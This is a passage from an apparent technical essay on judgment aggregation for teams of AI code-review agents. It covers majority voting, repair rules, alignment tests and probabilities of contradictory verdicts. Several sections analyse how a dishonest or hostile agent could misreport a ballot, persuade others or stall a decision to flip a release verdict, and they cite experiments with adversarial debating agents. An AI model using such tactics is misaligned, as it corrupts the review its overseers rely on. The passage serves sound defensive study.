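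Nehring and Puppe assume that every member draws on the same fixed set of preferences, so their domains are product domains. Saporiti and Tohmé study single-crossing preferences, which don't satisfy this assumption. Their voters and options are each placed in an order, and if one voter prefers the higher of two options, so does every later voter. In one of their examples, voters who differ in productivity choose an income tax rate.

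Saporiti and Tohmé show that no voter gains by lying under the rule that picks the median of the voters' favourite options. Under single-crossing, favourites never fall along the row, so the chosen option m is the middle voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is below m can only push the result up by lying. If that voter preferred some higher option to m, everyone further along the row would too, but the middle voter does not, because m is their favourite. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

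Single-crossing rules out a product domain, so the group cannot let each voter declare any preference and then apply the rule. Saporiti and Tohmé propose an indirect procedure in which the voters elect one of themselves as a representative, who then chooses the option.

A group can also fix one single-crossing list of rankings in advance. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, shows that on the largest such lists, the strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike and respect unanimity are exactly the extended median rules. These rules add n − 1 fixed ballots to the n real ones and take the median. If three agents grade a flaw from 0 to 3, fixed ballots at 0 and 3 give the ordinary median of their grades. Two fixed ballots at 0 give the lowest grade, and two at 3 give the highest.

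Saporiti and Tohmé's result also covers groups of voters who lie together. To move the outcome above m, a group needs at least one voter whose favourite is m or lower to vote for something higher, and that voter prefers m to the new outcome.

Majority voting on linked questions lacks this protection, even when the ballots are aligned. Suppose three agents hold the views YN, NN and NY, so the honest verdict is NN. The first agent cares more about recording the flaw than about b and c together, and the third cares more about b than about a and c together. If both vote YY, the verdict becomes YY and each gets the premise it cares about, which neither could have achieved alone. Both agents' preferences respect closeness, but the agents at the two ends of the row prefer YY to NN while the one in the middle prefers NN, so the preferences are not single-crossing. Aligned judgments therefore don't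 guarantee single-crossing preferences over whole verdicts.

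## What one dissenting or dishonest member can change

A single member can break alignment or value restriction by casting a different ballot. A team that has lost alignment may still reach a consistent verdict, depending on how close the votes are.

Five review agents vote on whether the code has a flaw and whether an attacker can reach it. Their views, with the answers in that order, are YY, YY, YN, NN and NN. The agents are aligned in the order listed, and the team adopts the middle agent's ballot, YN. The code is judged to have a flaw that an attacker cannot reach, so the release goes ahead. Now suppose that agent 5 votes NY instead of NN.

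| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Majority before the switch | Majority after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes (3–2) | yes (3–2) |
| b | yes | yes | no | no | no, then yes | no (2–3) | yes (3–2) |
| c | yes | yes | no | no | no | no (2–3) | no (2–3) |

Agent 5 has changed one answer. The team now holds that there is a flaw, that an attacker can reach it, and that the release should go ahead anyway.

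### When one stray ballot is enough

If one member of a team of odd size n votes NY and everyone else votes YY, YN or NN, the earlier condition for a contradiction becomes y + p > n/2, y + 1 > n/2 and y < n/2, where y is the number of YY ballots and p the number of YN ballots. Since n is odd, the last two inequalities leave only y = (n − 1)/2, and the first then requires p to be at least 1. A contradiction therefore arises exactly when (n − 1)/2 members vote YY and at least one votes YN. In a team of five, that means two YY ballots and at least one YN. With three YY ballots the team blocks the release, and with one it rejects b, so the verdict is consistent in both cases despite the NY ballot.

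The condition does not depend on how the stray member would otherwise have voted. If agent 5 had started at YY, the team would have blocked the release by three votes to two. Switching to NY would then have removed the majority for c but not the one for b, producing the same contradiction.

Larger teams are less likely to have the exact split that one ballot can exploit. If each of the other members picked YY, YN or NN at random, the NY ballot would produce a contradiction about 22 percent of the time in a team of three or five, 16 percent in a team of nine and 5 percent in a team of 21. Real agents don't pick at random, and a team evenly divided over whether to block will be near the exploitable split whatever its size.

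In one of the other two aligned patterns, the usual ballots are YY, NY and NN. If the stray ballot is YN, the same condition holds with a and b exchanged. In the other pattern, the usual ballots are YN, NN and NY. A stray YY does less damage there, because a and b both pass only if the other members split exactly evenly between YN and NY, with nobody at NN.

### How far a margin protects a verdict

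When one member changes a ballot, their vote on a question can switch between yes and no, so the difference between the yes and no votes changes by at most two. If the difference was at least three, the majority judgment on that question stays the same. If k members change their ballots, the difference changes by at most 2k, so the majority judgment cannot change if the difference was at least 2k + 1.

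A team can apply this rule after the vote without knowing who might have misreported or why. In a team of five, no single member could have changed the result on a question decided by four votes to one or unanimously. In a team of three, this holds only for unanimous votes. If every question in a consistent verdict has a margin of at least three, no single member could have changed any part of that verdict.

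In even-numbered teams, the result depends on how the team treats ties. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) considers the case where a tie counts as no. In a team of six, one changed ballot can then turn a 4–2 yes into a no, or a 3–3 tie into a yes. It cannot turn a 2–4 no into a yes, although the margin is also two votes.

Shu also measured how often the rule matters. Seven language models from seven companies judged whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct, without seeing one another's answers. They split four to three in 16.2 percent of cases. Shu then replaced one model's ballot with the result of running part of the code's test suite. When the replaced model was chosen at random, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the four-to-three cases and did not change on the rest.

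A hostile replacement ballot can have as much influence as that helpful one. A hostile agent that took over a randomly chosen seat could have flipped a four-to-three verdict only if it replaced one of the four members in the majority. By that count, it could have changed about 9 percent of the verdicts. The panel answered one question at a time, so the study gives no figure for contradictions between linked questions.

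### Why a member might cast the stray ballot

The arithmetic is the same whatever moves agent 5, but the right response is not.

Agent 5 may sincerely believe that an attacker could reach the suspect line and that nothing is wrong with it. The other four ballots fit a single scale of caution, but agent 5's does not, because it separates whether the line is flawed from whether an attacker could reach it. If agent 5 is honest, the contradiction accurately reflects the team's disagreement. The members disagree about both questions, and no single ordering of the members describes that disagreement.

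Agent 5 may instead believe NN and misreport. It gains nothing from this under majority voting, because it wants a and b to fail, and its switch leaves a accepted and causes b to be accepted too. Such a lie makes sense only if the agent expects the team to repair the contradiction in a way that suits it, or wants something other than a verdict close to its own beliefs.

An agent might also want to prevent the team from reaching a decision. In an odd-numbered team that votes by majority, nobody can keep a question open, but a set of answers that breaks the release policy may force another round of work. The higher quotas that guarantee consistency make stalling easier. With a quota of four votes out of five, any two members can keep any question open, and in a team of three that requires unanimity, one member can.

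Finally, if a team runs several copies of one agent, a fault or a hostile instruction in that agent can change all their ballots together. Suppose seven agents hold the views YY, YY, YN, YN, NN, NN and NN. The team accepts a by four votes to three and rejects b and c by five to two. If one agent switches from NN to NY, b still fails by four to three and the outcome is the same. If two copies switch together, b passes by four to three, and the team contradicts itself by accepting a and b but rejecting c.

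With k members at NY, a contradiction is possible when the number of YY ballots is any of the k values from (n + 1)/2 − k to (n − 1)/2, as long as the YY and YN members together carry a. Counting seats can therefore overstate a team's protection. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language-model judges overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges.

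The other members usually cannot tell which of these cases they face. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the procedure but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which break its rules on purpose, and assumes that reliable agents cannot tell them apart. A ballot of NY looks the same whether an honest dissenter or a saboteur casts it, so a team that discards such ballots as suspicious will sometimes discard the vote of its best-informed member.

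### Repairing a contradiction creates new openings

Majority voting is non-manipulable because it decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone. A team that follows the majority when the verdict is consistent, but repairs it when it is contradictory, can no longer decide each proposition separately. Every pattern of support for a single proposition also occurs in some profile with a consistent majority verdict. For example, any group can be the supporters of b if its members vote NY and everyone else votes NN. If the team's rule decided each proposition separately, it would therefore have to follow the majority on every profile, including the contradictory ones.

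By Dietrich and List's theorem, every repair rule of this sort is therefore manipulable on some profile. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a wider setting that includes averages and medians. In practice, it matters which profiles allow manipulation and which members can carry it out.

#### Deriving the conclusion from the premises

The simplest repair is premise-based voting. The earlier example of manipulation under this rule started from the ballots YY, YN and NY, whose majority verdicts contradict each other. If the honest majority verdicts are consistent and the team has an odd number of members, no single member can gain on c by voting dishonestly.

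- Suppose the team accepts c. Then more than half of the members vote YY, and they carry both premises by themselves. A member who opposes c is not one of them, so no change to that member's ballot can defeat a or b.
- Suppose the team rejects c. Because the verdict is consistent, at least one premise fails too. A member who supports c already votes yes on both premises, so a different ballot could only take votes away from them.

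The argument also applies to any number of members who share a view on c, because it doesn't depend on the member acting alone. A single member also cannot gain on a or b, which the team decides by ordinary majority vote. The rule can be manipulated only when the honest ballots are already contradictory.

An honest dissenter can create that situation. If agent 5 really believes NY, the honest ballots are YY, YY, YN, NN and NY, and the team derives that it should block the release. As in the earlier example, agent 5 can prevent the block by voting NN. The ballots then look aligned and don't reveal the team's second line of disagreement.

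The protection also covers only members who want the group to share their own view on c. If agent 5 believes NN but votes NY, the team blocks the release, a decision agent 5 itself thinks is wrong. An agent that wants a block for other reasons, or simply wants to do harm, can therefore get one with a single ballot, although three of the five agents vote against c.

#### Choosing the ballot closest to all the votes

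A team can instead use the median rule, which chooses the consistent ballot that disagrees least with the members' ballots. Each question on which a member's ballot differs from the consistent ballot counts as one disagreement. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, defend the rule as the fairest compromise, in the sense that it minimises the total distance members have to move. Before agent 5's switch, the rule chooses YN, with six disagreements. After the switch, the count is as follows.

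| Possible verdict | Agent 1 (YY) | Agent 2 (YY) | Agent 3 (YN) | Agent 4 (NN) | Agent 5 (NY) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| YN | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| NY | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| NN | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

On these questions the rule overturns whichever of the three majorities is narrowest, and here each has a margin of one, so three verdicts tie. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) defines this and similar rules to return every tied verdict, so a group that needs a single answer must add a tie-break. If the tie-break favours NY, an agent 5 that believes NN has moved the verdict from YN to NY. The team now denies the flaw, as agent 5 wanted, but accepts b, which agent 5 rejects. An agent that cares more about a than about b gains from this, and its preference respects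 closeness.

Some definitions would not count this as manipulation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) counts a member as gaining only if the new verdict differs from the member's true ballot on fewer questions. Agent 5's true ballot differs from YN and NY on one question each, so it gains nothing by this measure. Checking the four ballots shows that, under the median rule with ties broken in a fixed order, no member of an odd-numbered review team can reduce the number of differences by voting dishonestly.

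*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) uses a stricter definition, under which a full manipulation must remove some of the member's disagreements with the verdict without adding any. A related rule picks the consistent ballot closest to the majority verdict, ignoring the size of each majority. The paper shows that this rule prevents full manipulation when it breaks ties suitably. The result is of little help to the review team, because YY, YN and NY each differ from the contradictory verdict by one answer, so every contradiction ends in a three-way tie.

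These reassurances hold only for members who weigh all questions equally, and a review agent may well care more about whether there is a flaw than about whether anyone can reach it. The rule also weighs all questions equally, which Nehring and Pivato say looks arbitrary when premises and conclusions have such different roles. If disagreement on c counts double, YY drops out of the tie and the release goes ahead. If it counts half, YY is the only winner and the team blocks the release, so whoever sets the weights has more power here than agent 5.

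Removing ballots doesn't settle the verdict either. One of the rules that Lang and colleagues describe removes as few ballots as possible until the majority verdict is consistent. Here, removing any one ballot is enough, but the result depends on which one is removed. Without agent 5 the team accepts a and ties on the rest, without agent 4 it accepts a and b and ties on c, and without agent 1 it rejects c and ties on the rest. Together, these results allow any of the four distinct ballots as the final verdict.

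#### Deciding the questions in sequence

The third repair is to vote on the questions one at a time, which can make the result depend on their order. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) show in *The Condorcet set* that, on a given profile, the order matters exactly when the majority verdict is inconsistent. With agent 5 at NN, all six orders give YN. With agent 5 at NY, the result goes against the majority on whichever question comes last, as the table shows.

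| How the team settles its verdict | Agent 5 votes NN | Agent 5 votes NY |
|---|---|---|
| Derives c from the votes on a and b | YN | YY |
| Chooses the closest ballot | YN | YY, YN and NY tie |
| Votes in sequence, with c last | YN | YY |
| Votes in sequence, with b last | YN | YN |
| Votes in sequence, with a last | YN | NY |

Agent 5 therefore gains from the switch if it believes NN, cares most about *a*, and the team leaves *a* until last. If agent 5 also sets the order of business, it can put *a* last itself. A chair who casts no ballot also gains power from the switch, because the chair can now choose between blocking the release and letting it through.

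Deriving c from the premises is the best of the three repairs against members who lie to get their own view of c adopted, because their lies can help them only if honest ballots already conflict. It works less well against sabotage, because one false answer on b turned a release into a block. The team's protection against a saboteur depends on the margin on each premise, and here both premises were decided by one vote. A team that had noticed this could have asked for more evidence on the premises before deriving c.

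### When the bad member can also talk

The margin rule assumes that a member can change only its own ballot. But in many teams, agents exchange arguments before they vote, so one member may change several ballots even if it casts only one or none.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) made one of four debating agents hostile and did not count its vote, yet the accuracy of the other three agents' majority answers fell from 69 to 25 percent. Training the honest agents further on such debates largely removed the effect. The honest agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the size of the drop may not carry over to stronger models. No rule about margins could have prevented the drop, because the hostile agent had no vote.

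Other experiments found lone hostile agents much less effective. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read the answers and reasons of five others and then decided alone. The researchers instructed between zero and five of the others to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such agents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. The deciding agent thus behaved somewhat as if it were following the majority of the five.

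One exception was Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model, which lost accuracy with just one hostile agent. Longer arguments from a single hostile agent also did more damage than short ones, although they supported the same wrong answer. Ko and colleagues' hostile agents spoke once and followed a simple instruction, while the agent in Ju and colleagues' study was built to persuade and had several rounds to do it. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

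Discussion can also enlarge a majority. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge pieces of code, first independently and then in three rounds in which each model saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasons. On the 291 pieces that every model judged in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round, while accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. Of the verdicts that changed in the first round, 96.3 percent moved towards the majority the model had just seen.

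A lone dissenter, honest or not, usually gave in under these conditions. The outside check used in Shu's other study also lost its effect. Replacing one model's ballot with the result of a partial test corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 trials before the discussion and in none after any round of it. Before the discussion, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts had at least one dissenting vote. By the third round, all 22 of its wrong verdicts were unanimous.

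A seven-to-nothing vote would normally mean that no three members could have changed the result, but after a discussion it may mean only that the members copied one another. Shu's control experiments suggest that copying does not explain all of the agreement, since asking the models to look again, with no information about the others, produced about 80 percent of the rise in unanimity. When Shu showed the models random verdicts attributed to invented peers, 89.5 percent of those that changed their minds followed the random majority. A member that controls what the others believe about the state of the vote could therefore change more votes than one with a good argument.

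#### Stalling

Some procedures require agents to keep talking until they agree, and in these it is easier to block agreement than to control the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. Without any hostile agent, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on a number that one of them had proposed at the start.

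Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B. Agreement became even rarer, but the groups mostly failed by running out of time and seldom reached an invalid result. Even with no hostile agents present, mentioning in the instructions that there might be some lowered the share of successful runs with the same model from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

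A vote would have prevented the stalling. If eight honest agents and one hostile agent each submit a number and the group takes the median, it has an answer after one round. The hostile agent can move that answer only between the fourth-lowest and fifth-lowest of the honest agents' numbers.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same contrast. It compares procedures in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it with one in which the agents evaluate all the answers in a single round. Delays under the leader-based procedures grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents, while the single-round procedure took about 221 seconds however many there were.

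#### Faulty members and honest dissenters

Most bad members are probably mistaken rather than hostile. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into some agents' responses and compared team structures. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 percent of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5 and 23.7 percent. Letting agents challenge one another's output and adding an agent to inspect it recovered up to 96.4 percent of the errors. Both remedies rely on an agent saying that an answer is wrong, as an honest dissenter does.

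*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models when such a dissenter can prevail. In the model, agents sometimes keep a disagreement to themselves, come to believe an answer because they have stated it, reconsider when they meet dissent, and tend to move towards the correct answer when they do. A discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the rate w at which agents withhold dissent is below

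w* = g/(g + s),

where g is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and s is the rate at which they adopt an answer they have stated. If the two rates are equal, discussion can rescue the team only when agents withhold less than half of their disagreements. If s is three times g, the limit falls to a quarter. Instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion in the experiments, as the model predicts.

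This complicates any attempt to protect a team against stray ballots. Pressuring agent 5 to conform would restore the row YY, YY, YN, NN, NN and the consistent verdict, even if agent 5 were the only member who had understood the code. Shu advises consulting an outside check on the first, independent ballots, before the members see one another's verdicts or look again. A review team can do this with little effort by recording sealed ballots on a, b and c before any discussion. If agent 5's sealed ballot is NY, the team has a reason to test whether an attacker can reach the line, and it can see from the margins that the result of that one test could decide the release.

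## How to test a team's recorded verdicts for alignment

A team that has kept its members' sealed ballots can check afterwards whether the members were aligned. Ten members can stand in a row in more than 3.6 million orders, so trying them all would be slow. A quicker method uses the distance between two ballots, which is the number of questions on which they differ. YY and YN are at distance 2 because they differ on b and c, while YN and NN are at distance 1.

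For complete ballots, the test has four steps:

1. Pick any ballot.
2. Find the ballot furthest from it, choosing freely if several tie.
3. Sort all the ballots by their distance from that furthest ballot.
4. Count how often the answer to each question changes along the sorted row. The ballots are aligned exactly when no answer changes more than once.

### Why sorting finds the row

If the ballots are aligned, they can be ordered so that each answer changes at most once, which means that an answer never changes back later in the order. So if one ballot is between two others, the distance between the outer two is the sum of their distances to the middle one.

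In an aligned row, the distance from any ballot never shrinks as one moves away from it in either direction. The ballot furthest from it is therefore at an end of the row, or identical to the ballot there. Two ballots at the same distance from that end are identical, because every answer that has changed by the earlier one in the row has also changed by the later one. Sorting the ballots by distance from that end therefore restores the row, except that identical ballots may swap places. Conversely, if no answer changes more than once along the sorted order, the ballots are aligned in that order.

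Elkind and colleagues describe tests of this kind for single-crossing rankings, where the distance is the number of pairs of options that two voters rank differently. The simplest test tries each voter in turn as the end of the row. They also prove that distances alone can replace the final step. For yes-or-no ballots, it is enough to compare the sum of the distances between neighbours with the distance between the two ends. If the sum is larger, some answer changes and then changes back along the row.

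*Structure in Dichotomous Preferences* (Elkind and Lackner, 2015) studies the same condition in committee elections under the name "voter extremal interval". It means that the voters can be ordered so that, for each candidate, those who approve are all together at one end. Replacing "approves the candidate" with "accepts the proposition" gives unidimensional alignment. The test can therefore handle ballots that leave questions open, as long as it treats each proposition and each negation as a separate item that a member either accepts or does not.

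### The test on the five review agents

Before agent 5's switch, the ballots were YY, YY, YN, NN and NN. The ballot furthest from agent 3's is YY, and sorting by distance from YY leaves the agents in their listed order. Along that order, the answer to each question changes at most once, so the team is aligned.

After the switch, the ballots are YY, YY, YN, NN and NY. The ballot furthest from agent 1's is agent 4's NN, at distance 3. Sorting from agent 4 gives the following row.

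| | Agent 4 (NN) | Agent 3 (YN) | Agent 5 (NY) | Agent 1 (YY) | Agent 2 (YY) | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from agent 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | |
| a | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| b | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| c | no | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |

The answer on a changes three times, so the team is not aligned. Swapping agents 3 and 5, who are tied, fixes a but makes the answer on b change more than once. The distances also show that the team is not aligned. Neighbours are 1, 2, 2 and 0 apart, a total of 5, but the two ends are only 3 apart, and in an aligned team these figures would be equal. The tie was already a warning, because agents 3 and 5 are equally far from the end but cast different ballots.

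### Testing for value restriction

The tester can check for value restriction without sorting. For each minimal inconsistent set, the tester lists every pair of propositions in it and crosses out the pairs that at least one member accepts together. If every set has at least one pair left, the verdicts are value-restricted.

For the review team, {a, b, not-c} is the only set with more than two members.

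| Pair | Accepted together before the switch by | Accepted together after the switch by |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| a and not-c | Agent 3 | Agent 3 |
| b and not-c | Nobody | Agent 5 |

Longer sets have more pairs, but each ballot can also cross out more of them. List and Pettit's employees vote on three premises and a conclusion, so the set has four propositions and six pairs. Each employee accepts a different two of the premises and rejects the conclusion, which crosses out three pairs. Together, the three employees cross out all six.

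Finding the minimal inconsistent sets is the slow step. It is part of checking the agenda, so a team that uses the same questions for every review has to do it only once.

### Measuring a near miss

Large groups easily fail a yes-or-no test. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of complete rankings. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2012) shows that if many voters rank four candidates abcd and many others dcba, one extra voter with the ranking abdc stops the profile from being single-peaked.

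Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, call voters who don't fit the common order mavericks, and count them to measure how far an electorate is from being single-peaked. Other measures count the candidates to remove, the candidates to remove from each ballot separately, or the extra orders needed so that every voter fits at least one. These measures can give different numbers for the same electorate. In an example from Erdélyi and colleagues with 202 voters and five candidates, removing two voters, two candidates, or one candidate from each of two ballots makes the electorate single-peaked, while one extra order is enough to fit everyone.

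Elkind and colleagues report a method for counting how many voters must be removed to make a set of rankings single-crossing, and it applies directly to judgments. It fixes one voter as the end of the row, then looks for the longest sequence of voters whose disagreements with that voter are nested, each including all the earlier ones. Agent 3 disagrees with agent 4 on a, agent 5 disagrees with agent 4 on b, and agents 1 and 2 disagree with agent 4 on all three questions. With agent 4 at the end, the longest nested sequence is therefore agents 4, 3, 1 and 2, or the same with agent 5 in place of agent 3. No other choice of end gives a longer sequence, so one member must be removed. On this agenda, the number of members to remove is always the size of the smallest of the YY, YN and NY groups.

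Finding the fewest questions to remove to make judgments aligned is easier than finding the fewest options to remove to make rankings single-crossing. The ranking problem is NP-complete because removing an option also removes every comparison that involves it. A question can be removed from a judgment agenda on its own, so the nesting method works again, using a list for each question of the members who differ from the end member. With agent 4 as the end member, the lists are agents 1, 2 and 3 for a, agents 1, 2 and 5 for b, and agents 1 and 2 for c. The list for c fits inside both of the others, but neither of those fits inside the other. Dropping a or b therefore restores alignment, but dropping c does not.

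A finer measure counts the individual answers that members would have to change. For rankings, finding the smallest such number is NP-complete, and since rankings are a special case of judgments, no fast general method is likely. The count is simple for the review team. A member at YN or NY can move to NN by changing one answer, while a member at YY must change two, so the minimum number of changes is the smallest of the number of YN ballots, the number of NY ballots and twice the number of YY ballots. After agent 5's switch, the minimum is one.

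Value restriction is harder to restore. Finding the fewest members to remove is NP-complete for rankings, and therefore for judgments in general, because one member may supply the last missing pair in several sets at once. With a single set, as in the software review, it is enough to remove the supporters of the pair that has the fewest.

These numbers don't show whether the majority verdict is consistent. The teams YY, YY, YY, YN, NY and YY, YY, YN, NN, NY are both one member away from alignment, but only the second has an inconsistent majority verdict. The Young rule instead counts the fewest members to remove before the majority verdict becomes consistent, which is zero for the first team and one for the second. Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) illustrates the rule with a profile in which there are four ways to choose the three members to remove. The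 count therefore measures the size of the problem but doesn't identify the members who caused it.

Majority voting on judgments stays non-manipulable even when the ballots are not aligned. Faliszewski and colleagues note that choosing the median voter's favourite, however, is strategy-proof only when the electorate is single-peaked. If it is nearly single-peaked, a maverick may gain by lying and can move the winner from the median to an extreme.

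### Small teams and unanimous teams pass easily

Two members are always aligned, because one can stand on the left and the other on the right. Dietrich and List note that all their conditions based on orders hold trivially in this case. A large team that casts only two different ballots is also aligned, since everyone with the same ballot can stand together. A team of seven whose members all vote YY passes too, but that doesn't show how they would divide on a harder case.

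A team's verdicts can fail the alignment test only when members cast at least three different ballots in a vote. A report on the team's alignment should therefore give the number of votes where this happens and the failure rate among them, as well as the overall rate. Otherwise a procedure that makes members copy one another will score better than one that lets them disagree.

The usual proximity score, the largest share of members who fit one order, has a similar weakness. For the review team it can never fall below two thirds, because the smallest of three groups cannot contain more than a third of the members. In a team of five it is always 0.8 or 1.

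### How often independent members line up by chance

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) provides a baseline model in which every member has the same chances of casting each ballot and members judge independently of one another. Suppose five agents fit this model, and each agent's answers to a and b are also independent, with a 90 percent chance of yes on each. An agent then votes YY with probability 0.81, YN or NY with probability 0.09 each, and NN with probability 0.01.

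The team is aligned when at least one of YY, YN and NY is missing. The chance that all five agents avoid YY is 0.19⁵, or about 0.0002, and for YN and NY it is 0.91⁵, or about 0.6240, each. These add up to 1.2483, but the sum double-counts votes in which two of the ballots are missing. The chance that YN and NY are both missing is 0.82⁵, or about 0.3707, and the chance for each of the other two pairs is 0.1⁵. Subtracting these leaves 0.8776. Adding back the chance that all three are missing, 0.01⁵, doesn't change the rounded result. Alignment therefore fails in about 12.2 percent of votes.

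Four combinations of ballots make the team contradict itself.

| YY | YN | NY | NN | Ways to assign to five agents | Chance at 90% yes | Chance at 50% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Total | | | | 150 | 3.3% | 14.6% |

Each entry at 90 percent is the number of ways multiplied by the probabilities of the ballots. The first is 60 × 0.81² × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.01. At 50 percent, all four ballots are equally likely, so the chance of misalignment is the 390 misaligned profiles counted earlier divided by all 1,024, or 38.1 percent.

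Verdicts can be consistent without alignment. At 90 percent, nearly three quarters of the misaligned votes do produce a consistent verdict, almost always because three agents vote YY, one votes YN and one votes NY. The gap between alignment and consistency widens as the team grows.

| Members | Misaligned, 90% yes | Contradictory, 90% yes | Misaligned, 50% yes | Contradictory, 50% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
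| 3 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 3.3% | 38.1% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 31.2% | 1.4% | 78.1% | 20.1% |

At 90 percent, a larger team is more likely to include all three troublesome ballots, but it is also more likely to have a clear majority for YY. A team that treated misalignment as a warning would therefore get more false alarms as it grew.

A high rate of alignment is not enough to show that a team's members differ along one line, because five agents with no shared dimension are aligned in almost 88 percent of votes at these settings. A study would have to find clearly fewer misaligned votes than chance produces. In 100 votes, chance would produce about 12, and anything from 6 to 18 would be unremarkable.

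Real members don't all have the same chances. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) relaxes this assumption by letting an adversary pick each member's chances from a given set, and works out the highest and lowest likelihood of a contradiction. A study can also avoid the assumption by shuffling the recorded answers at random. In the aligned team YY, YY, YN, NN, NN, there are ten ways to reassign the two yes answers on b while keeping everyone's answer on a, and four of them give an aligned team. One aligned vote like this is therefore weak evidence, but a long run of them would be hard to explain by chance.

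### What a study of real agents must record

A study needs every member's answer to every question, including the conclusion c, because vote totals don't show whether a team is aligned. If a and b each pass by three votes to two, the ballots may be three YY and two NN, which are aligned, or YY, YY, YN, NN and NY, which are not. If the researchers infer c from a and b, they will miss members who accept both premises and still answer no. In an aligned team of odd size, the majority verdict matches the middle member's ballot on every question, so if that ballot is inconsistent, the team's verdict is too.

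The study also needs ballots from before and after any discussion. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) offers a model for the design. The researchers used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers again. For each issue, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common order, before and after the weekend. The share rose, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more.

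They also measured agreement on the options themselves, which did not generally increase. This comparison is essential for AI agents because a panel that moves towards unanimity, as Shu's did, becomes aligned whether or not its members have found a common way of seeing the dispute. Recording the underlying model's answer without any discussion would also help, since *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the final majority usually matches it. That answer is only a point of comparison, because members that share training data and prompts can make the same mistakes, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out.

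Finally, the questions must have known answers and known difficulty. List shows that if both premises are true and each member has between a 50 and about a 71 percent chance of judging each premise correctly, a contradiction becomes almost certain as the group grows. If members are more accurate than that, the chance of a contradiction falls towards zero. If at least one premise is false, the chance of a contradiction falls towards zero whenever members are more than 50 percent accurate.

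The same factors matter in a team of five. If both premises are true and the agents are right 70 percent of the time, 42 percent of votes are misaligned and 22 percent are contradictory, both higher than if they guessed. At 90 percent accuracy, the figures are the 12.2 and 3.3 percent calculated above. But if the code has a flaw that attackers cannot reach, only 1.5 percent of votes are misaligned and 0.2 percent are contradictory at the same 90 percent accuracy. A test set of mostly harmless code would therefore make almost any competent team look aligned. The set should include enough cases in which both premises are true, at several levels of difficulty, and the study should report results for each level separately.

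## Whether teams of similar language models line up

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often teams of language models are aligned, how often they meet value restriction, or how often their majority verdicts on linked questions contradict one another. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), which reviews earlier work on collective decisions, suggests a reason by treating accuracy, dependence between members and logical coherence as separate criteria. Researchers who build panels of AI judges usually compare the verdicts with human labels or assess how reliable they are, while coherence across linked questions is studied in judgment aggregation.

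There is strong evidence that language models resemble one another, but this is only indirect evidence that teams of them line up. There is almost no evidence that their remaining differences lie along one line. Many teams consist of copies of one model, which presumably see a problem in the same way. If such agents differ only in degree, they can be ordered along a line, which makes their majority verdicts consistent. Majority verdicts can also be consistent without such an ordering.

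### How often models make the same mistake

Two competent models agree on most questions because both are right. To judge how similar two models are, researchers therefore look at the questions that both get wrong.

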